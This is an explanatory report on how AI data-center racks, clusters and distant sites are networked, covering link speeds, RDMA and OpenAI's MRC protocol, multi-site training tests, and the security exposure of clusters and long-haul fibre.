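# How AI data-center racks are networked, and what it means for security and control

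## What connects AI racks, and where the public internet comes in

An AI data center is a building full of computers that train artificial-intelligence models or run them for users. Its basic unit is the rack, a cabinet that holds servers and the switches that connect them. Most of the computation happens on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many simple calculations at once. NVIDIA, which makes most of these chips, fits 18 trays of processors and nine trays of switches into one GB200 rack, for a total of 72 GPUs (NVIDIA, 2025). Such a rack draws about 140 kilowatts, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). The largest models need thousands of racks, and how well their GPUs work together depends on the links between the racks.

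A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training sets the weights. The GPUs process a batch of text, measure how far off the model's predictions were, and calculate how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. These results form the gradient, a list as long as the list of weights. The GPUs use the gradient to adjust the weights, then start the next batch. Inference means using the finished model. A user sends text, and the model produces an answer without changing its weights.

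One GPU would take far too long to train a large model, so engineers spread the work across many. In the most common scheme, data parallelism, groups of GPUs hold identical copies of the model and each group processes a different part of the data. The groups therefore compute different gradients, which they have to combine before changing any weights. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) explains that no worker can start the next step until every worker has finished this exchange, so the slowest worker limits the speed of the whole job. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), from Lablup, a company that makes cluster-management software, covers 73 days of training jobs on 63 servers with 504 GPUs. Operators repeatedly withdrew suspect servers, including some that were merely slow, and three of the 63 accounted for more than half of all withdrawals.

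### How fast the links are

Bandwidth is the amount of data a link moves per second. Latency is the delay before the data arrives. A company can add bandwidth by laying more cable, but distance sets a minimum latency, because light travels through glass fibre at a fixed speed, about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Network engineers usually measure data in bits, while chip makers often use bytes, which are eight bits each.

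Inside a rack of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, each GPU exchanges data with the others at 1.8 terabytes per second over NVLink, NVIDIA's own type of connection. That figure combines both directions, so the speed each way is 0.9 terabytes, or 7.2 terabits, per second. Between racks, the speed from GPU to GPU is 800 gigabits per second, according to Microsoft. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits per second.

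For scale, one full gradient for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, is about 2.7 terabytes at 32 bits per number. The research group Epoch AI uses this model as its example.

| Link | Speed one way | Time to send 2.7 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| GPU to GPU within a rack | 7.2 terabits per second | 3 seconds |
| GPU to GPU between racks | 800 gigabits per second | 27 seconds |
| Cluster to the owner's outside network (minimum that NVIDIA recommends) | 200 gigabits per second | under 2 minutes |
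| Home upload | 60 megabits per second | about 4 days |

The times for the first two links overstate the delay in a real cluster, where each GPU usually holds only a slice of the model and thousands of links work at once, while a home user has only one link. Epoch AI calculates that ordinary data-parallel training of DeepSeek v3 at home speeds would take 5,000 years, because it requires about 235,000 updates and each would take eight days to send and receive.

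The gap between the fastest and slowest links is growing. NVIDIA's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is now in full production. NVIDIA's NVLink page lists 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU within the rack, though the rack's own specifications list 3 terabytes per second. The link between racks doubles to 1.6 terabits per second per GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

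### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is to keep all the racks at a single site. Microsoft designed each of its Fairwater data centers, in Wisconsin and near Atlanta, to run as one cluster, with room for hundreds of thousands of GPUs on one network. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives xAI's Grok 3 as an example of a model trained at a single site.

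A second arrangement joins several sites of one company over private fibre. Companies usually do this to get enough electricity. The largest training runs drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and projections for 2030 reach five gigawatts, which is hard to obtain in one place. Koley and Singh (2026) point out in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* that data travel more easily than power. Google therefore puts data centers near energy sources and spreads the work across them on its own long-distance network. Microsoft has 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre for the same purpose. Some of the cable is new, and the rest is cable the company had bought years earlier and repurposed, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, but neither has published the distances between the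 sites.

Neither of these arrangements normally sends training traffic over the public internet. The evidence comes mostly from the companies' own accounts, written partly to sell cloud services, but the economics support it. GPUs make no money while they wait for data, and a company that can afford a frontier cluster can afford private cables. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, says the internet is both too slow and too unreliable for frontier runs.

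In the third arrangement, many owners contribute machines and connect them over the public internet despite those handicaps. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, this way. It used DiLoCo, a method in which machines work alone for many steps between exchanges, and the machines synchronised only about every 38 minutes. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of this kind used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models. It thought frontier companies were unlikely to adopt the approach because they can build more efficient data centers instead.

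The fourth arrangement is for finished models, which users normally reach over the public internet through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other software). The service may be spread across several clouds and kinds of chips. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company offers its Claude models directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, runs them on three families of chips, and splits each large model over tens of chips or more.

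Writers on policy often run the second and third arrangements together. Epoch AI and Transformer both use "decentralized training" for one company's linked sites as well as for a crowd of volunteers. Kryś and colleagues separate the two by asking how many parties supply the computers and in how many places. One party with many places gives what they call distributed training, in which a central body coordinates distant pools of hardware. Many parties with many places give decentralised training, in which a community provides the hardware and no central body coordinates it. (They leave a question mark where many parties would pool their chips in one building.)

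"Multi-site training" is a clearer name than "distributed training" for the one-company case, because every frontier run is now distributed over many GPUs, even inside one building. The definition of decentralised training is stricter than current practice, since Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training protocol is yet fully decentralised. A more usable test is whether the hardware has many owners and is connected over the public internet. The difference matters to governments because a multi-site run has one company behind it, with large buildings and a power contract, whereas a fully decentralised run might have no one they could contact.

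### Three networks inside a cluster

Within a site, different kinds of traffic run on different networks, which vendors divide up differently. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture* lists four networks, while Cisco, which makes network equipment, lists three for a cluster of GB300 racks. Sorting the links by purpose removes most of the disagreement.

The workload network, which engineers call the back-end or east-west network, carries the data for the calculation itself. It includes NVLink within the rack and the faster cable network between racks. The front-end or north-south network connects the machines to storage, users and outside services. The management network connects to a separate controller in each server, switch and power unit, which lets staff configure or restart equipment even when its main processor has failed. This network needs little bandwidth. In NVIDIA's design, each tray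 of GPUs has a management port of one gigabit per second and four workload ports of 400 or 800 gigabits per second.

A single training step uses these networks unevenly. Training data come in from storage over the front-end network. Each GPU then calculates its part, and GPUs that share one copy of the model exchange intermediate results several times per layer, which is why engineers try to keep them within one rack or server. The GPUs then exchange gradients once per update, usually through an operation called all-reduce, which adds up the gradients from all the GPUs and gives each GPU the total.

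*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for GPUs to combine their gradients. One arranges the GPUs in a ring. If there are four, each splits its gradient into quarters, and in every round it passes one quarter to its neighbour, which adds its own values. After three rounds, each GPU holds a different quarter of the gradient, summed across all four GPUs. In three more rounds, they pass the finished quarters around the ring until every GPU has the whole combined gradient. With *p* GPUs and a gradient of size *M*, the ring takes 2(*p* − 1) rounds, and each GPU sends 2*M*(*p* − 1)/*p*, which stays below 2*M* however many GPUs take part.

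The number of rounds grows with the number of GPUs, however, and each round adds some delay. A thousand GPUs in a ring need 1,998 rounds. A branching tree needs only about 20, but the links near its root can become bottlenecks. The ring is therefore better for large gradients, where bandwidth is the main limit, and the tree is better for small messages, where delay matters more.

A network card reads the gradient directly from one GPU's memory, and another card writes it into the next GPU's memory. This technique, called remote direct memory access (RDMA), bypasses the servers' main processors. None of this traffic needs to leave the workload network. From time to time, though, the job sends a checkpoint out to storage. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights and training state, and it can run to terabytes.

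A user's request takes a different route, which Cisco's *A Day in the Life of a Prompt White Paper* (2026) traces. The browser encrypts the text and sends it over the public internet to a gateway, which checks the user's credentials and limits. A router then picks a model, a region and a cluster. The request arrives at a server through the front-end network, and the server's ordinary processor turns the words into numbers and copies them into GPU memory. If the model spans several GPUs, they exchange intermediate results over the workload network while producing the answer. The answer goes back through the processor to the browser piece by piece.

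In Cisco's worked example, the first piece of the response appears after about 350 milliseconds, including 40 on the network and 120 waiting in a queue. Ordinary internet links are adequate for this because a request is a small amount of text, unlike a gradient, which is terabytes of data.

The user's packets stop at the server's processor, but the server belongs to all three networks, and NVIDIA's trays have ports for each. How well the networks are separated therefore depends on the design. In the cluster that Lablup studied, the workload, storage and management networks are physically separate. In NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, a design for its B300 machines, user and management traffic share physical equipment and are separated by software settings in the switches. This saves hardware, but the separation then depends entirely on those settings.

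### What "connected to the internet" can mean

When people say that a cluster is or isn't connected to the internet, they may mean any of at least four kinds of connection. A cluster can have any one of them without the others.

Computers on the public internet may be able to open connections to an AI cluster. A public model service must allow this, at least at its gateway. Attackers could break in through any server that accepts outside connections, including one exposed by mistake.

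A training cluster with no public users often still downloads software and data from outside. In NVIDIA's GB200 design, for example, the network that handles user logins also connects to code repositories and outside data sources. Harmful software can come in with a download, and weights or data can leave over a connection that the cluster itself opened.

Racks are also connected in a third sense, through remote administration, because staff usually manage them from elsewhere. NVIDIA's design makes the management network reachable from the customer's corporate network and adds a link to the building-management system that handles cooling and power. An intruder with an administrator's password might not need access to the workload network, because the management controllers can restart or reconfigure the machines on it.

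Finally, a company may send encrypted traffic between its own sites over cables that it shares with others. This gives outsiders no way to log in, and they would need the encryption keys to read the traffic. They could still cut the cable, or watch how much data passes, when, and between which addresses. Kryś and colleagues suggest that such patterns might reveal that separate pools of computers are working on one training run. They also note that INTELLECT-1's machines communicated only about every 38 minutes, and that an operator could make a run harder to recognise by deliberately varying the interval.

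## How racks are joined inside one site

Within a site, training traffic crosses two networks. The scale-up network joins the GPUs in one rack so closely that software can treat them as a single large processor. The scale-out network joins the racks to each other. In NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the scale-up network is nine times as fast per GPU as the scale-out network.

### Inside the rack

Every GPU in an NVIDIA rack connects to a set of NVLink switches, so it can reach any of the other 71 at the same speed and with the same delay. *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age*, Shainer's article on NVIDIA's blog, reports that a bundle of more than 5,000 copper cables joins them. Together the cables carry 130 terabytes per second.

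Equal access matters most for mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many specialised parts, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. The experts sit on different GPUs, so any GPU may suddenly have to send data to any other.

The switches in the newest racks also do some of the arithmetic. In a ring all-reduce, each GPU sends an amount of data almost twice the size of the gradient. If the switch adds up the gradients as they pass through, each GPU sends its gradient only once. NVIDIA says this can cut all-reduce traffic by up to half.

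Google's scale-up network is much larger, joining 9,600 of its own TPU 8t training chips in a three-dimensional grid. Opposite edges of the grid connect, so each line of chips forms a ring. Each chip has direct links to its neighbours, and data for a distant chip pass through the chips in between. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) calculates the longest path in a smaller grid of 8 by 8 by 16 chips. The farthest chip is halfway round the ring in each dimension, so data reach it in 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. The grid suits training in which chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, but it is slow when any chip may need data from any other. Google therefore chose a different layout, with at most seven hops, for its serving chip, the TPU 8i.

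### Between racks

The scale-out network relies on RDMA. A program on the receiving server sets aside a region of memory and registers it with the network card, which issues a key. The program passes the key and the memory address to the sender. The sender's card can then write directly into that region. The receiving card checks the key and places the data in memory.

Two kinds of network carry RDMA. InfiniBand, which comes from supercomputing, has its own switches and a central controller that configures them. Each switch forwards a packet only when the next switch has room for it, so packets rarely get lost. The other kind, RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE), runs on the same family of equipment as ordinary office and data-center networks. Oracle built its first large GPU clusters with RoCE, partly because engineers already knew how to run and secure Ethernet. It later added InfiniBand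 for its GB200 racks.

RoCE is now the dominant open standard in AI clusters, according to *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sohan, Spada and colleagues, 2026), but it has weaknesses at large scale. Each connection follows a single path, so two busy connections may share one cable while other cables sit idle. If a packet is lost, the sender resends it and everything sent after it. To avoid losses, operators usually let an overloaded switch signal its neighbours to pause, which can also delay traffic headed elsewhere.

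These delays are a serious problem in synchronous training, where every step waits for the slowest worker. A step can involve many millions of transfers, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026). If one transfer in a million arrives late, and delays are independent, a step with a million transfers has a 63% chance of at least one late arrival (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63). With ten million transfers, a late arrival is almost certain. Engineers overlap transfers with computation, so a slightly late transfer may not slow the step, but a very late one leaves every GPU in the job waiting, even if the average transfer is fast.

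Link failures used to do more harm than delays. OpenAI says that a single broken link would often crash a job, which then had to restart from its last checkpoint.

### Getting more ports from the same switch

In May 2026 OpenAI released Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), an extension of RoCE that it had developed over two years with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Anyone can use the specification. MRC's designers planned the protocol and the cabling together.

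Large clusters arrange their switches in tiers. Each switch in the lowest tier connects half its ports to GPUs' network cards and half to the tier above, so the links going up have as much capacity as the links from the GPUs. If each switch has *k* ports, a lower switch serves *k*/2 GPUs and an upper switch can connect to *k* lower switches. Two tiers can therefore join *k*²/2 GPUs, and three tiers can join *k*³/4.

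Each switch in OpenAI's example carries 51.2 terabits per second, enough for 64 ports at 800 gigabits per second. Two tiers of these switches can connect at most 2,048 GPUs, and three tiers at most 65,536. Both are fewer than the 100,000 GPUs that Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026) set out to connect in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*.

One solution is to split each 800-gigabit network card into eight 100-gigabit links and run each link to a different switch. The same switch can then offer 512 ports at 100 gigabits, so two tiers of switches can connect 512²/2 = 131,072 GPUs. The cluster has eight of these networks, called planes. Every GPU has a link into each plane, so its total bandwidth stays the same.

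| | One plane at 800 gigabits, three tiers | Eight planes at 100 gigabits, two tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most GPUs it can join | 65,536 | 131,072 |
| Switches needed at that size | 5,120 | 6,144 |
| Switches per thousand GPUs | 78 | 47 |
| Switches on the longest path | 5 | 3 |
| Lower switch's upward capacity lost with one link | 3% | 0.4% |

The new layout needs three-fifths as many switches per GPU. It also needs two-thirds as many optical parts, because it has two levels of cable instead of three.

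However, thin links overload more easily than thick ones, and an ordinary RoCE connection could use only one of the eight planes because it is confined to one path.

### How MRC moves a packet

MRC therefore spreads each connection over many paths. The sender typically picks 128 to 256 of them, divided equally among the planes, and changes path with every packet. Packets then arrive out of order, but each one carries its own memory address and key, so the receiving card can put it in the right place immediately. MRC supports only writing to remote memory, not reading from it, because that is all the training software needs.

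The receiver reports which packets have arrived, so the sender resends only the missing ones. Switches mark packets that meet congestion, and the receiver reports the mark to the sender, which then avoids that path for a while. If a packet is lost, the sender immediately stops using its path and later sends small probes to check whether the path works again. Araujo and colleagues say that detecting and bypassing a broken path takes a few tens of microseconds. A conventional network could take seconds or tens of seconds, according to OpenAI.

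A packet can also go missing on a working path when many machines send data to the same GPU at once and fill the last switch's memory. The switch can then trim the packet, which means it discards the contents and forwards the header ahead of other traffic. When the bare header arrives, the receiver requests the packet again. This request indicates that congestion caused the loss, so the sender can keep using the path.

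In most data centers, the switches run software that works out routes and recalculates them after a failure. OpenAI and Microsoft turned this off because MRC was already steering around failures, and a second system that changed routes a moment later would only disrupt its choices. Instead, the sender writes the route into the packet's destination address as a list of switches. Each switch finds its own number, shifts the address to reveal the next number, and looks that up in a table that staff filled in at installation. This method is called source routing, and MRC uses a version called SRv6. Oracle also runs training clusters this way, according to *SRv6 for AI Backends* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body.

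Other companies don't have to copy the whole design. Sohan and colleagues list packet spreading and selective acknowledgement as mandatory, and trimming, source routing and the use of several planes as optional.

### What OpenAI saw in use

OpenAI has trained several models over MRC, including recent frontier models for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's training networks have millions of links. During one very large run, several links between the two tiers dropped out and came back every minute, with no measurable effect on training. Staff gave the repairs low priority and left the links in service while working on them.

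Whole switches also failed. During a run on 75,000 GPUs, operators had to reboot four upper-tier switches. Araujo and colleagues describe one that stayed powered on but stopped forwarding packets. About a quarter of the job's connections lost packets, roughly 580,000 in total. Training slowed briefly but recovered while the switch was still broken, and the reboot had no effect on training. The network team did not need to warn the people running the job.

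Faults next to a GPU are more serious because its network card has only a few links. In a run on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical part repeatedly cut four links, three of them to servers in the job. The whole job lost about 25% of its speed for a minute and then recovered. MRC also reacts more slowly to these faults, since a card may need a few seconds to move all its connections off a dead port and signal other machines to avoid it. If the optical part on the card fails, all the card's links go down and its connections fail.

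That cluster used four 200-gigabit links per card instead of eight 100-gigabit links. At that link speed, each switch in OpenAI's example has 256 ports, which limits a full-speed, two-tier network to 32,768 GPUs. A larger job would need more than one such network or would have to run with less capacity between the tiers.

These accounts come from the companies that built MRC, and none of them had a large cluster to compare it directly with RoCE. Araujo and colleagues made the comparison on 64 GPUs. In an all-reduce with large messages, RoCE usually reached about half the possible speed on a single connection. It was faster with 16 connections, but still slower than MRC with one. When the researchers dropped 1% of packets at random, RoCE became almost unusable and MRC fell to about a third of its intended speed. On a separate set of 16 servers, seven machines sent data to one while another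 transfer went to an idle machine in the same rack. This unrelated transfer slowed by about 25% with RoCE and not at all with MRC.

The best large-scale evidence is a test on 42,000 GPUs in which each network card reached 92 gigabytes per second, 92% of its maximum. But each server exchanged data only with a neighbour, which is easier for a network to handle than many machines sending to one.

NVIDIA's Spectrum-X Ethernet also addresses RoCE's problems, by preventing packet loss and letting the switches adjust routes. Shainer says it achieves 95% of full throughput, against about 60% for standard Ethernet. These are NVIDIA's figures for its own product, but they suggest MRC is not the only way to avoid collisions.

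### Fairwater and Google's Virgo

Microsoft uses MRC inside its Fairwater data centers. Each has a two-tier Ethernet network linking its racks, with switches that run SONiC, Microsoft-developed network software that works on equipment from several manufacturers. The buildings have two storeys so that engineers can stack racks above one another and use shorter cables. A Fairwater site with hundreds of thousands of GPUs on one network, which Microsoft allows for, would exceed the 131,072 in OpenAI's example and so would need less capacity between tiers or switches with more ports. Microsoft's description does not specify which.

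Newer switches could raise the limit. NVIDIA's Spectrum-6 chip carries 102.4 terabits per second, twice as much as the switches in OpenAI's example, but each Vera Rubin GPU also has twice the network bandwidth. Splitting that bandwidth into eight 200-gigabit links per GPU would give 512 ports per switch and the same limit of 131,072 GPUs. Splitting it into sixteen 100-gigabit links would give 1,024 ports per switch and raise the limit to 524,288 GPUs, if the equipment allowed it.

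Google uses a similar layout with different chips. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes Google's Virgo network, which also has two tiers and several independent planes. Virgo joins 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or about 14 of the 9,600-chip groups. A separate network, Jupiter, connects the chips to storage and ordinary servers and carries training traffic between sites.

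Google's account of reliability focuses more on chips and servers that stall. Koley and Singh explain that Google's software finds and isolates the stalled machine, and the customer can then restart the job from a checkpoint. MRC would not remove the need for this, because rerouting traffic does not help when the destination machine has stopped.

### A network that trusts its machines

All these designs protect training from accidents such as broken cables and crashed switches, but they largely depend on the machines being trustworthy. RDMA lets one server write into another's memory without involving the processor that would normally supervise the transfer. MRC also lets the sender choose the route, which the switches then follow. A short status message is enough to make another network card stop using a plane. This trust saves time and keeps the work going in a cluster with one owner and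 one job, but an intruder who controls one of the servers may be trusted in some of the same ways.

Oracle says InfiniBand was also designed with a "single trusted administrative domain" in mind. A cloud company, however, may rent neighbouring servers to customers who fully control them, so Oracle had to add its own barriers. Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues had already found in *ReDMArk* that RDMA's built-in protections were insufficient against attackers on the network or on a connected machine.

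Manufacturers are adding protection. NVIDIA says that Vera Rubin racks can encrypt traffic between GPUs over NVLink, that their network cards can encrypt traffic between racks, and that customers can check whether the hardware and software match approved versions. Encryption would stop someone who taps a cable from reading the gradients. It offers much less protection against an intruder on a server already in the job, because that server must decrypt the data to do its work.

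## How sites are linked over private fibre, and how sites and cables are protected

The two-tier network in OpenAI's example can join 131,072 GPUs. At 140 kilowatts per 72 GPUs, the racks would draw about 255 megawatts, not counting cooling. In the US, requests to connect loads of more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. Utilities are also wary of building power lines for one very large customer, because demand for AI could fall or the customer could go bankrupt. They see several smaller contracts in different regions as less risky.

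Smaller sites can also use existing power plants. A grid has to meet its highest demand of the year, so some plants stand idle most of the time. Epoch AI cites an estimate that US grids could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers if the centers cut their consumption for 22 hours a year. Microsoft says it built its second Fairwater site so far from the first because land and power were available there.

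Permits are one reason for a company to build at a single site. A company with many sites has to satisfy many local authorities, and a cable that crosses state lines needs permits of its own.

### Light, distance and delay

Light takes about five microseconds to travel one kilometre through glass fibre, so it takes at least 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometres, and a reply takes another 5. Long routes also need amplifiers, usually every 60 to 100 kilometres, because the light fades.

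| Length of fibre | Delay one way | Message and reply | Amplifier stations on the way | Data sent at 800 gigabits per second before a reply can arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.05 ms | 0.1 ms | none | 10 megabytes |
| 100 km | 0.5 ms | 1 ms | 0 or 1 | 100 megabytes |
| 1,000 km | 5 ms | 10 ms | 9 to 16 | 1 gigabyte |
| 4,500 km (roughly coast to coast in the US) | 22.5 ms | 45 ms | 44 to 74 | 4.5 gigabytes |

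Real delays are longer because cables follow roads, railways and power lines instead of straight lines, and because the equipment along the route adds some delay.

A long link carries many signals over one fibre by giving each its own wavelength of light, as *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) describes. A device called a multiplexer merges the wavelengths into the fibre, and another device separates them at the far end. With 64 signals of 400 gigabits per second, one pair of fibres carries about 25.6 terabits per second in each direction.

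For distances under about 50 kilometres, a company can plug the optical parts directly into its ordinary network switches and lay thousands of fibres. Most of the cost is in digging the trench, so extra fibres are cheap. Longer routes need more specialised equipment, such as amplifiers, which strengthen the light without converting it into electrical signals. After thousands of kilometres, the signal may be too distorted for amplification to work, and a regeneration station has to read the data and send it again.

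The largest cloud companies prefer to build their own networks, as Patel and colleagues found, but they can also lease an unused fibre and attach their own equipment at both ends. Or they can lease capacity on a telecom company's equipment, which leaves more of the link under that company's control. Cloud customers can now get private links between providers as well. *Microsoft and AWS launch a managed multicloud interconnect* (de Looper, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, launched such a service in September 2026, aimed at AI workloads.

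### Controlling congestion from far away

Distance makes it harder for a sender to avoid overloading the network. When two machines in a building are connected by 100 metres of fibre, a congestion warning can come back in about a microsecond, after the sender has transmitted only 100 kilobytes. If the fibre is 1,000 kilometres long, the sender will have transmitted a gigabyte before the warning arrives.

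Telecom companies traditionally handle congestion with deep buffers, large memories in the switches that hold excess packets until the line clears. NVIDIA's *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories* argues that deep buffers suit AI training badly because packets wait for unpredictable lengths of time as the buffers fill and drain, which delays synchronous training.

NVIDIA's scale-across equipment, Spectrum-XGS, instead checks how far apart two machines are when they open a connection. It uses that distance to choose paths and set how quickly the sender transmits. In NVIDIA's own test, all-reduce ran up to 1.9 times as fast as over standard Ethernet equipment, but the sites were only 10 kilometres apart, so the test is weak evidence about links a hundred times longer.

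Operators can also reserve the line between sites. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes 64 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in three data centers, joined by an optical network with fixed delays and no packet loss. Such a network lets RDMA run between sites much as it does inside one.

### Two tests at 1,000 kilometres, with opposite results

NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion weights, on 3,072 GPUs in a single data center in Chicago. It then trained the model with the same number of GPUs split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. A message and its reply took 21 milliseconds between the sites, roughly twice the minimum for that distance. The two-site system ran at over 96% of the single-site speed, with the GPUs using 49% of their theoretical computing power, compared with 51% at one site.

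The software did this by combining the gradients in three steps. First, the GPUs in each data center added up their gradients so that each GPU held the local total for one slice. Each GPU then exchanged only that slice with the other data center. Finally, the GPUs at each site shared the completed slices with each other. The long link therefore carried one combined gradient from each site instead of a separate gradient from every group of GPUs. The software also split the transfers into chunks and sent them while the GPUs were still calculating.

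*Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) reached a much more pessimistic result. The researchers, who work for the fibre manufacturer Corning, simulated training GPT-3, an older OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on 8,192 GPUs in two data centers. With H100 GPUs, training took about 26 times as long over 1,000 kilometres of ordinary fibre as over 300 metres. With A100s, which are about a third as fast, it took four times as long over the greater distance as over the shorter one. They concluded that the best distance is between 10 and 100 kilometres.

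Much of the difference probably comes from how often the GPUs have to wait. The Corning simulation synchronises the sites layer by layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so if none of those exchanges overlapped, the messages and replies would spend almost a second in transit for every update, compared with about ten milliseconds for one combined exchange.

More bandwidth hardly helps in the layer-by-layer case. At 800 gigabits per second, a 100-megabyte message takes one millisecond to send and five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. Doubling the bandwidth saves half a millisecond, and in the simulation it improved the share of time spent computing by at most 0.66%. Hollow-core fibre, in which light travels about 50% faster because it passes through air, reduced the slowdown from 26 times to 17 times.

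NVIDIA's test is better evidence of what is possible because it used real machines, but it was small, with about 3% as many GPUs as a 100,000-GPU cluster. NVIDIA also does not report the link's bandwidth, so its cost is hard to judge. Training becomes more sensitive to delay as GPUs get faster, because they finish their calculations sooner and have less work to do while they wait.

Many multi-site runs avoid the problem by using neighbouring buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a network that joins several nearby data centers. Each complete copy of the model stays inside one building or one zone of a building, so the most frequent exchanges never cross between buildings. Only the gradients cross, over links with about 36% of the capacity available inside a zone.

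### Wisconsin to Atlanta

Microsoft's dedicated wide-area network, the AI WAN, connects its Fairwater sites with each other and with older AI clusters. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025. Microsoft's announcements don't give the distance between the Atlanta and Wisconsin sites, but Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* puts it at roughly 700 miles (about 1,130 kilometres). Over that distance, the delay is at least 5.6 milliseconds each way.

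Microsoft's figure of 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre may
 represent far shorter cable routes. In a second announcement, Microsoft gives the figure as over 120,000 "new fiber miles" across the US in a year. Engineers usually count every fibre in a cable separately, so a single 700-mile cable with 171 fibres would contain about 120,000 fibre miles.

The announcement also came before the Wisconsin site was ready. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reports that Microsoft finished its first data center there in June 2026. TMTPost's *微软美国威斯康星州数据中心投运*, a Chinese news brief, says the equipment had started up in April.

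Linked sites do not necessarily train one model together all the time. Training now has several stages, and some need much less communication than others. Data Center Frontier says the first and most delay-sensitive stage, pre-training, typically stays at one site. Another site can generate artificial training data, test the model, or run reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. The trade-press article was written partly with GPT-5, but this division of work is consistent with the physical limits on communication over distance. Microsoft says the network lets several sites cooperate on "nearly real-time" training, but does not name a model trained that way.

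### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Epoch AI examined whether a company could run one synchronous job over many more sites. Its design puts data centers near 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern US, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and links the sites with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The data centers would hold about 51,000 racks with 3.7 million GPUs in total.

The example model has 72 trillion weights and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that the GPUs could usefully process 1.1 billion tokens before each update. Training would then take about 1.8 million updates of 4.8 seconds each. To keep the slowdown below 5%, the sites must exchange gradients in about a quarter of a second.

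Light takes 24 milliseconds to cover the whole network. At 16 bits per number, the gradient is 1.15 petabits (1,150 terabits), so a link of 6 petabits per second takes another 192 milliseconds to send it. The total is about 0.22 seconds, just within the limit. An office internet connection of 10 gigabits per second could exchange gradients in a second only for a model with 560 million weights.

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, mainly for trenches, fibre and switches. That is less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Each link would also need 7,500 signals at 800 gigabits per second, each with an optical transceiver (a combined transmitter and receiver) at both ends. A ring of 23 sites would need about 345,000 transceivers. At a hypothetical $10,000 each, they would add about $3.5 billion, which is small beside the $150 billion that Epoch AI estimates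 for the racks. Its conclusion that the network is affordable would therefore hold even with a large error in the price.

Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to build larger single sites first. A long network has more parts that can fail, and it complicates the training software. Any future method that needs heavy communication would also have to run at a single site. The company Crusoe, for example, designed a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming to grow to 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI thinks most developers will use sites of up to about one gigawatt, then join several when they need more than 10 gigawatts in total.

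Crossing an ocean would be harder, because undersea cables contain few fibres. MAREA, the existing Atlantic cable that Epoch AI uses as an example, carries 200 terabits per second. Meta has since announced a petabit-scale cable between the US and France, according to DCD's *Meta plans Petal, the first transoceanic subsea cable at petabit capacity*. One petabit per second would be five times MAREA's capacity but a sixth of the capacity of one link in the 10-gigawatt design.

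### Tapping and encryption

Someone who can reach a private cable can still tap it. Bending a fibre sharply makes a little light leak out, and a detector can read the signal from that light without breaking the connection. The operator may notice the lost light, but a careful tap takes very little. Amplifier huts are easier to tap because they are often unattended, the fibres end in connectors there, and many amplifiers have a port where technicians can sample the light.

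In 2013 the *Washington Post* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that American and British intelligence agencies had copied data from the private links between Google's data centers and between Yahoo's. Google sped up its work on encrypting the links between its data centers.

An AI company's link may carry complete model weights as well as gradients. Data Center Frontier lists checkpoints, which contain the weights, among the traffic on Microsoft's AI WAN. At 16 bits per number, the weights of DeepSeek v3 take up 1.3 terabytes, which could cross one fibre pair at full capacity in under half a second. An eavesdropper who didn't know when the weights would be sent would have to store about 3 terabytes every second, which is expensive but might not stop an intelligence agency.

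Encryption makes a recording useless without the keys. The most common method on Ethernet links is MACsec, which encrypts each packet between two neighbouring devices and detects changes to it, but leaves the devices' hardware addresses readable. Because MACsec protects only one hop at a time, any switch along the route has to decrypt the packet and encrypt it again. A station that contains switches therefore needs keys and should have stronger protection than an amplifier hut, which needs no keys because amplifiers never read the data.

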